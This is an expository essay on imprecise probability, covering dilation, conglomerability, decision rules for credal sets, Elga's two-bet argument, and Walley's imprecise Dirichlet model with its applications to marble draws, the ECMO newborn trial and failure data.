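The fan's interval widened when she learned something. In some cases a person can be sure in advance that this will happen, whatever she learns. Let H be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be an event, independent of H, whose probability u is completely unknown to her. She is about to learn whether "H if and only if U" is true.

This statement is true if H and U both occur, which has probability u/2, or both fail, which has probability (1 − u)/2, so its probability is 1/2 whatever u is. The probability of heads is u if the statement is true and 1 − u if it is false. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1 whether she learns that the statement is true or that it is false. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of this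 effect.

Dilation can occur without total ignorance. In an example from Miranda, someone draws a ball from an urn with one green and one red ball, then draws a second ball from one of two other urns, chosen according to the first ball's colour. Each of these two urns holds two green balls, one red ball and two of unknown colour. If the second ball is green, the probability that the first was green changes from exactly 1/2 to an interval from 1/3 to 2/3. If the second is red, the interval is 1/4 to 3/4.

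The philosopher Roger White regards dilation as a defect. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, someone takes a proposition you know nothing about and its negation, writes whichever is true on the heads side of a coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. Seeing the proposition land face up seems to tell you nothing about whether the coin landed heads. White also appeals to the reflection principle, which requires your present opinion to match what you expect your future opinion to be. If you know that your probability for heads will soon be the interval from 0 to 1, it seems your probability should already be that interval.

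Dilation is also a practical problem because it conflicts with the well-known Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. Suppose a bet on heads costs 0.45, and someone chooses whichever option has the highest lower prevision. She would buy the bet now, for an expected profit of 0.05. If she first has to learn whether the statement is true, she will refuse the bet, so she would pay almost 0.05 to avoid learning it.

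Defenders answer that the statement is relevant to heads for every value of u except 1/2. If U were certain, she could infer from the statement that the coin landed heads. She doesn't know whether the statement supports heads or tails, and the wide interval represents this uncertainty. Each distribution in her credal set also satisfies reflection, since u and 1 − u, each with probability 1/2, average to 1/2. The two future intervals are the same, but a distribution that makes heads likely in one case makes it unlikely in the other.

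Her prices are also consistent, because two gambles can be worth more together than separately. She would pay nothing for a bet on heads that is called off if the statement is false, and nothing for one that is called off if it is true. Together, the two bets make up an ordinary bet on a fair coin, for which she will pay anything below 1/2.

This is a good answer to White because it explains why the bettor's precise price disappears when she can no longer hold both halves of the bet. But the information can still leave her worse off, and how much worse depends on how she chooses when her prices don't settle a decision.

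### Conglomerability

In dilation, today's price lies within the range of tomorrow's possible prices. If there are infinitely many things a person might learn, today's price can lie outside that range. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) discusses an example that de Finetti published in 1930. Someone chooses a positive whole number at random, and we give a probability of 1/2 to its being odd. We then divide the numbers into groups of one odd number and two even numbers: {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. Once we learn which group the number is in, the probability that it is odd seems to be 1/3, whichever group it is.

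Conglomerability rules this out. Suppose exactly one of a set of events must occur, and a person would accept a gamble after learning which one, whichever it was. Conglomerability requires that she accept the gamble now. When the set is finite, this follows from coherence, because her present expectation under each distribution is an average of her expectations conditional on the events.

In de Finetti's example each group has probability zero, so Walley could keep the 1/2 and reject the 1/3. He could not do the same in another example, from his own book. An integer is positive with probability 1/2, and each positive integer n has probability $2^{-n}/2$. Otherwise it is negative, but each particular negative integer has probability 0. Suppose someone is about to learn the integer's size but not its sign. Every possible size has positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies, and it will make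 her certain that the integer is positive whatever size she learns.

An opponent can exploit this if he can combine infinitely many deals. He buys a bet on "positive" from her for 0.51 and arranges, for every possible size, to sell it back to her for 0.99 if the number has that size. Exactly one of these arrangements takes effect, and she loses 0.48. With finitely many arrangements she might avoid this loss, because the number might be larger than any size they cover.

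Walley thought that a rational person should not be open to such a loss. He also wanted her to be able to update on any partition, a set of mutually exclusive events that covers all the possibilities. Miranda notes that coherent updated prices exist for a partition only if the original prices are conglomerable for it. De Finetti accepted probabilities like the ones in these examples and rejected conglomerability. Williams followed him, with a version of coherence that combines only finitely many deals. A precise probability that takes infinitely many values must be countably additive to be conglomerable on every partition, so Walley has to exclude a precise model of a whole number chosen with equal chances.

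Williams's version of conditional coherence is easier to work with. Every coherent lower prevision is the lower envelope of some set of precise conditional previsions, as in the envelope theorem, and a smallest coherent extension to new gambles always exists. Under Walley's version, when a partition is infinite, a coherent lower prevision may not be the lower envelope of any set of coherent precise previsions, and natural extension may not give the smallest coherent extension.

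Miranda describes a case with two unknown numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Someone's price for x is 1, and her price for y is also 1 whatever x turns out to be. A gamble pays 0 if x and y both equal 1 − 1/n for the same whole number n, and pays 1 otherwise. Once she learns x, she must be practically certain that y is closer to 1 than any given number of this form, so the gamble is worth 1 to her. Conglomerability requires the gamble to be worth 1 before she learns x as well, but natural extension gives it a value of 0. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) notes that the correct extension can also be hard to compute.

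Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) treats conglomerability as a minimal requirement for sequential prediction and notes that some classical prediction rules fail it. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) connects conglomerability with reasoning by cases, in which a conclusion that holds in every case must hold overall. By contrast, *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) studies belief change with full conditional previsions, for which coherence amounts to avoiding sure loss, and refers to Williams for the theory.

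The two versions agree on finite problems like the football match. For infinite problems, Walley's argument is strong if a person really can face infinitely many conditional deals at once. Pelessoni and Vicig reply that someone who follows Williams never agreed to that test, and that judging her by it is inconsistent. Their reply seems logically right, though she still has to accept that she will change her mind in a direction she can already predict.

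### Whether natural extension concludes too little

Updated prices can also be too vague to use. Walley discusses an example from Nic Wilson and Serafín Moral in which an expert judges that B is certain given A, and that C has a probability of at least 0.999 given B. If the second number were 1, C would be certain given A. With 0.999, natural extension allows the probability of C given A to be anything from 0 to 1.

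To see why, let A mean that an animal is a penguin, B that it is a bird and C that it can fly. All penguins are birds, and we suppose at least 999 birds in 1,000 can fly. It doesn't follow that any penguin can fly, because penguins might be the exceptions.

Walley defends the weak conclusion with a consistency principle. Any further judgements that are consistent with the expert's original ones should also be consistent with what we infer from the original ones. Suppose we inferred that C has a positive lower probability given A. The expert could then add that A has a probability of at least 0.001 and that A and C never occur together. These additions are consistent with her original judgements but contradict the inference. Natural extension is the strongest rule that satisfies the principle, so any stronger conclusion must rely on an assumption that she didn't state.

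Such assumptions may be reasonable, and a small one can make a large difference. If the expert judges that A has a probability of at least 0.01 given B, the probability of C given A must be at least 0.9. For example, if penguins made up 1% of birds and only 0.1% of birds could not fly, at most a tenth of penguins could be flightless. If the expert instead judges that A and C are independent given B, the lower bound rises to 0.999.

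Walley's reply shows that natural extension is the right rule for working out what someone's judgements imply. People also want a system to make sensible guesses when they have said too little, which natural extension does not do. Walley accepts default assumptions for this purpose, provided that users can see and withdraw them.

### Choosing between actions

We choose between actions by treating each one as a gamble whose payoff is the utility of its result. With a precise probability, a person picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a credal set, different actions may have the highest expected utility under different distributions in the set.

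Under Walley's rule, a person prefers action X to action Y if the lower prevision of the difference between the two gambles is positive, $\underline{P}(X - Y) > 0$. This means that she would pay something to exchange Y for X. An action is maximal if she prefers no other available action to it, and she may choose any maximal action. Comparing the intervals for two actions can miss a preference. For example, the fan's probability intervals for a win and a draw overlap, but she prefers a bet on a win plus 0.01 to a bet on a draw, because the lower prevision of the difference is 0.01.

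The maximality rule prevents the imprecise ticket buyer in de Finetti and Savage's example from choosing her smaller bundle, because it does worse than the larger one in every outcome.

Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, requires an action to be best for some distribution in the credal set. Another rule picks the action with the highest lower prevision. The three rules can disagree. Suppose someone knows nothing about the probability of an event A and can choose between a bet that pays 1 if A occurs, a bet that pays 1 if A does not occur, and a sure 0.45.

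| Option | Lower prevision | Maximal | E-admissible | Highest lower prevision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A occurs | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 if A does not occur | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.45 for certain | 0.45 | yes | no | yes |

The sure payoff of 0.45 is maximal because each bet has a lower expectation under some of the probabilities considered for A. It is not E-admissible because, whatever the probability of A, at least one of the bets has an expectation of 0.5 or more.

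Supporters of E-admissibility can say that nobody with a definite opinion about A would take the sure amount. But this person has no definite opinion, and knowing that one of the bets is better doesn't help her if she can't tell which. The disagreement disappears if she can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. Her expectation is then 0.5 whether or not A occurs, so the sure 0.45 is no longer maximal.

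Maximality is the most permissive of the three rules, since any action the other two select is also maximal. Choosing the action with the highest lower prevision has the advantage of nearly always giving a single answer. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses this rule to explain the choices in Ellsberg's puzzle. Walley thinks that all methods of ranking actions completely are somewhat arbitrary, and that imprecise judgements may leave several reasonable choices.

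### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues against that freedom in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, claiming that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of his example, someone knows nothing about the bias of a coin. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one after the other. The tails bet wins 15 if the coin lands tails and loses 10 if it lands heads. The heads bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

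The expectation of each bet alone ranges from −10 to 15, so she may refuse the tails bet. She may then refuse the heads bet for the same reason and end up with nothing. A person with a precise probability always takes at least one bet, because she accepts the tails bet if her probability for heads is below 0.6 and the heads bet if it is above 0.4. Elga argued that no satisfactory rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both.

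That claim was too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, in a separate reply, pointed out that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded this in an erratum. Choosing the option with the highest lower prevision also rules out refusing both if she looks ahead. Once she holds the tails bet, adding the heads bet turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5, so she knows she would accept it. Accepting the tails bet therefore leads to 5, while refusing it leads to 0. But if she considers each bet in isolation, the same rule makes her refuse both.

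Looking ahead helps less with maximality. If she chooses a plan for both bets at the start, the rule excludes refusing both, because accepting both is better by 5 in every outcome. But if she has already refused the tails bet, the heads bet is a risky bet that she may decline. To avoid refusing both, she has to remember her plan and stick to it, although the heads bet itself gives her no reason to.

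In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that a person with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and point out that the rule favoured by Chandler and by Sahlin and Weirich has counterintuitive results in other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets on a coin.

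Elga's example shows that someone who applies maximality one decision at a time can miss a sure gain, even though her prices are coherent and she could have foreseen it. This is a reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't show that she should have invented a probability for the coin.

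## Learning from counts with the imprecise Dirichlet model

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) asked what a person can learn from data if, unlike the football fan, she starts with no opinions. She has a closed bag of coloured marbles and no idea which colours are in it. She draws six marbles, putting each one back, and sees blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. She wants to know the probability that the next marble is red, but she can't list the possible outcomes.

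Each colour j makes up an unknown share $\theta_j$ of the bag. A Bayesian needs a prior distribution over these shares, and the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_j \theta_j^{\,s t_j - 1}.$$

Here $t_j$ is the share she expects colour j to have, and the weight s measures how firmly she holds these expectations. The $t_j$ are positive and add up to 1. If she draws N marbles and $n_j$ of them have colour j, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $\prod_j \theta_j^{\,n_j}$. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with $n_j + s t_j$ in place of $s t_j$. The probability that the next marble has colour j is its new expected share,

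$$\frac{n_j + s t_j}{N + s}.$$

This is the proportion she would get by adding s imaginary marbles, in the proportions t, to the ones she drew.

She has no evidence for any particular t. The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) therefore fixes s and uses every possible t, so that her credal set contains all Dirichlet distributions of weight s. She updates each of them by Bayes' rule and takes the lowest and highest results. For a colour seen n times in N draws, letting its t approach 0 and then 1 gives

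$$\underline{P} = \frac{n}{N+s}, \qquad \overline{P} = \frac{n+s}{N+s}.$$

Before the first draw, the lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1. After N draws, the gap between them is s/(N + s), so it falls to 1/2 after s draws.

With one red marble in six draws, the probability of red is between 0.125 and 0.375 for s = 2, and between about 0.143 and 0.286 for s = 1. The model also bounds the probabilities of claims about the bag's contents. Lee reworks Walley's example in *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* and finds that, for s = 2, the probability that at least half the marbles in the bag are red is between 0.008 and 0.227.

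### Representation invariance

A uniform Dirichlet prior adds one imaginary marble of each colour on the list. If the list has k colours, the probability of red after the six draws is 2/(6 + k), which is 0.25 for two colours and 0.2 for four. Other standard priors also make the probability depend on the number of colours listed, which is a problem. Jeffreys's prior adds half a marble per colour, and Perks's divides one marble equally among the colours. The table uses Lee's figures.

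| Prior | Two shades of red, and "other" | Red and "other" | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Jeffreys | 0.267 | 0.214 | 0.188 |
| Perks | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.179 |
| IDM, s = 2 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

Under Walley's representation invariance principle, inferences should not depend on the list of outcomes used to describe the data and the event of interest. The IDM satisfies this principle. Merging two colours adds their values of t and leaves s unchanged, and the model allows every t, so the bounds are the same before and after the merger.

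Haldane's prior, the limiting case with s = 0, is precise and also satisfies the principle, since it gives red a probability of 1/6 whatever the list. But with this prior, a single red draw would make her certain that every marble is red.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out another weakness of the precise priors. With two colours, the symmetric priors give red a probability of 1/2 both before any draws and after drawing 100 red marbles and 100 of the other colour. Under the IDM with s = 2, the interval for this probability shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.495, 0.505].

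Under the principle, the upper probability of a new colour doesn't depend on how many colours have already appeared. With s = 2, it is 1/4 after six draws whether all six marbles were blue or each was a different colour, though most people would expect a new colour much more in the second case. Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, count this among the model's disadvantages. They find the principle reasonable for precise probabilities, but they don't think the gap between lower and upper probabilities has to obey it. In their view, a more detailed record allows more detailed conclusions but leaves less information about each category, so more imprecision is natural.

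Walley's principle is convincing when we ask whether the next marble will be red, since the answer shouldn't depend on whether we distinguish blue from green. It is much less convincing for questions about new colours, because the variety seen so far is evidence of how likely they are.

### Two treatments for newborns

Walley's second example comes from trials of conventional therapy and extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborn babies with cardiorespiratory failure. In ECMO, a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. According to Ware, a biostatistician at Harvard, doctors began to investigate ECMO for newborns in the late 1970s, although a trial in adults had not shown better survival.

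All nine babies who received ECMO survived, as did six of the ten who received conventional therapy. We can apply the IDM to each group separately, with survival and death as the categories. For s = 2, the probability that the next baby survives is between 9/11 and 1 with ECMO, and between 6/12 and 8/12 with conventional therapy. The expected advantage of ECMO is therefore between 0.15 and 0.50. The probability that ECMO has the higher true survival rate is between 0.815 and 1.

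Bernard reports that Walley suggested s = 1 for each group, which raises that lower probability to 0.946. The upper probability that ECMO is no better is then 0.054, which equals the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist test for such tables.

Walley also asked when such a trial should stop. Under the maximality rule from the previous section, a doctor who cares only about the next baby's survival prefers ECMO as soon as the lower prevision of its advantage is positive. The lower prevision here is 0.15, so she should no longer choose the treatment at random. But suppose she thinks ECMO's other risks and costs are as bad as a 0.3 drop in the chance of survival. The net advantage is then between −0.15 and 0.20, so she prefers neither treatment and can reasonably continue the trial.

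The doctors did stop randomising after these 19 babies. Ware defended the decision with a Bayesian analysis, in which a prior that ignored recent experience with conventional therapy gave a probability of only 0.01 that ECMO was inferior. The IDM's upper probability that ECMO was inferior is 0.054 for s = 1 and 0.185 for s = 2. Each analysis favours ECMO, but with so few patients the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

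*Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* develops this approach into a protocol for running trials. It mathematically defines equipoise, the state in which the evidence doesn't favour either treatment enough for the next patient to decline randomisation. The paper applies the method retrospectively to a trial of two drugs for nausea after surgery.

### The choice of s

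Bernard describes the choice of s as a compromise. The value of s should be large enough for the IDM's bounds to include the answers of other reasonable methods, but not so large that the bounds become too wide to be useful.

One argument for s = 1 comes from Perks's prior. As we vary the list of colours, the probability it gives red after the six draws ranges between 1/7 and 2/7, which are the IDM's bounds for s = 1.

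The stronger argument comes from frequentist statistics. Suppose ten trials give eight successes, and we test the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 1/2. The p-value can be anywhere from 11/1024 to 56/1024, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether we count the observed result itself as "more extreme". The IDM with s = 1 gives the hypothesis these same two values as its lower and upper probabilities, so its conclusions hold whichever of these stopping plans the experimenter had. Bernard notes that Walley later extended this result to a broad class of stopping rules.

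The case for s = 2 is that s = 1 leaves out some reasonable priors, such as the uniform prior for two colours, which has a total weight of 2. Similarly, when we estimate the average of a quantity with many possible values, s must be at least 2 for the model to include a prior under which the average is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. Bernard regards the choice of s as unsettled.

Some critics think that s = 1 and s = 2 are both too small, because they allow too strong a conclusion from a single draw. After one red marble from an unknown bag, the lower probability that the next is also red is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2.

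Zero counts cause a different problem. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, consider a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component and one involved two. Suppose an engineer expected beforehand that at most 1.5% of failures would involve exactly three components. With s = 2, the data lower this bound to about 0.08%. Such failures are rare anyway, so seeing none in 36 is weak evidence for such a large drop. Troffaes and colleagues prefer to let s range from 1 to 10, which gives an upper bound of about 0.33%. They chose the upper limit for s by asking how many single-component failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure.

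This criticism applies to a version of the model in which the engineer's opinion restricts t. If the model allows every t, as in the marble example, s = 2 gives an upper bound of 2/38, or about 5%, which is not overconfident. The overconfidence comes from combining a small s with a prior bound already close to zero.

The choice of prior can matter even when the sample is large. Bernard gives the example of 100 observations with none of the kind in question. If none of 100 marbles is red, for instance, the probability that more than one marble in 1,000 is red lies between 0 and 0.905 for s = 1. The interval is wide because a sample of 100 is too small to settle a question about one marble in 1,000.

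### Near-ignorance

The IDM is vacuous about the colour of the first marble, but not about everything. If the first marble has colour i, the probability that the second has a different colour j is $s t_j/(s+1)$. Adding up over all pairs of different colours, the probability that the first two marbles differ is

$$\frac{s\left(1 - \sum_i t_i^2\right)}{s+1}.$$

With two colours, this is largest when both values of t are 1/2, and for s = 2 the upper probability is then 1/3. So before seeing any marbles, she will sell a bet on "different" for any price above 1/3. If she knew nothing about the shares, she would ask at least 1/2, because the marbles differ half the time if the bag is evenly split.

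Some opinion of this kind is needed to learn from data. Walley showed in his 1991 book that if a person's beliefs about the shares are completely vacuous, they stay vacuous whatever data she sees. He proposed near-ignorance instead, in which her beliefs are vacuous about some questions, such as the colour of the next marble, but not about all of them. Near-ignorance is an attempt to combine coherence, learning from evidence and invariance under irrelevant changes of description, which the philosopher Seamus Bradley lists as three things we want from rational beliefs.

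This attempt can fail if she sometimes misreads a colour. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, add a small probability of error to the model. Suppose that the bag holds only red and blue marbles, and that she mistakes one colour for the other with probability ε. She draws one marble and records it as red. Under a prior that expects a share t of red marbles, the probability that the next marble really is red is

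$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,t\,(1+st) + \varepsilon\,(1-t)\,st}{(1+s)\,[(1-\varepsilon)\,t + \varepsilon\,(1-t)]}.$$

If ε is zero, this simplifies to (1 + st)/(1 + s), which is never below 1/(1 + s). If ε is positive, however small, the expression goes to 0 as t goes to 0, and to 1 as t goes to 1. Her probability for red therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, and more draws don't narrow that range. With s = 2 and two marbles recorded as red, the interval is 0.5 to 1 if errors are impossible and 0 to 1 if they are possible but very rare.

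The extreme priors cause this. Someone who is almost certain that the bag has no red marbles will treat each record of "red" as a mistake.

*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version for all near-ignorant sets of priors. If the probability of the data varies continuously with the shares and is positive for every possible set of shares, then any quantity with vacuous bounds before the data still has vacuous bounds afterwards. The paper also gives exact conditions for learning about the next marble under the IDM. The lower probability of red rises above 0 only if she makes a record that only a red marble could have produced, and the upper probability falls below 1 only if she makes a record that a red marble could not have produced. A medical test with both false positives and false negatives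 never meets either condition, so she would learn nothing about whether the next patient is ill from any number of results.

Bayesians usually ignore very small error rates, which does little harm with a single prior but completely changes the answer with the IDM. Applying the model to the recorded colours and correcting for errors afterwards does not work either. For example, if none of ten records is red, the error rate ε is 0.2 and s is 2, it gives red a negative upper probability.

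She can learn again if she excludes the extreme priors. If ε is 0.01, s is 2 and she requires t to be at least 0.01, one record of red gives a lower probability of 0.17 that the next marble is red. However, her beliefs about the first marble are no longer vacuous, and she has to justify the cutoff. Piatti and colleagues nevertheless suggest looking for very weak priors that are still stronger than near-ignorance, even if this means giving up the idea that prior beliefs should not depend on the list of colours.

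That seems the right response, because the priors that cause the problem are absurd. In the 2005 paper's example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the upper probability reaches 1 only because of priors with t above 0.99999. But the result undermines the claim that the IDM lets people start from ignorance in practice, since few real observations are free of error.

### A nonparametric alternative

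Coolen and Augustin avoid priors and the choice of s. They imagine a wheel with a spinning arrow, on which each colour occupies a single segment of unknown size. They represent the N past draws as N lines on the wheel and assume that the next draw is equally likely to fall in each of the N slices between neighbouring lines. A slice between two red lines must be red, because red has only one segment. A slice between a red line and a blue line could be red, blue or a colour not yet seen.

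If a colour has appeared n times in N draws, and at least one other colour has appeared, its lower probability is (n − 1)/N and its upper probability is (n + 1)/N. For Walley's six marbles, the methods compare as follows.

| Next marble | IDM, s = 1 | IDM, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (seen once) | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.333 |
| Green (seen twice) | 0.286 to 0.429 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.167 to 0.5 |
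| Blue (seen three times) | 0.429 to 0.571 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| Any new colour | 0 to 0.143 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |

Under this method, a colour's lower probability stays at zero until the colour has appeared twice, so seeing one red marble doesn't commit anyone to betting on another. The upper probability of a new colour depends on how varied the observed colours are. It is 1/6 after six blue marbles and 1 after six marbles of different colours.

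In return, Coolen and Augustin give up representation invariance. Suppose that four draws give one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble. The probability that the next marble is red or yellow is then between 0 and 1. If we record only that two marbles were "red or yellow" and two were "other", the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. They reply that we should not judge the second answer as if we still had the detailed record. This is fair if the details are lost, but someone who has them can narrow her interval just by describing the marbles more vaguely.

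The method is also less versatile. It gives probabilities for the next observation but not for the contents of the bag, and it has no simple way to include prior opinions. Without the assumption that each colour has a single segment, all the bounds would be vacuous.

In *A New Method for Multinomial Inference Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Lawrence, Murph and colleagues (2024) keep representation invariance but change the framework to Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns probability to sets of possibilities without dividing it among their members. They object that the IDM gives any exact hypothesis, such as that precisely half the marbles are red, an upper probability of zero. Their method can leave such a hypothesis plausible. A single Dirichlet prior also gives exact hypotheses zero probability, so the objection applies equally to the Bayesian methods that Walley wanted to replace.
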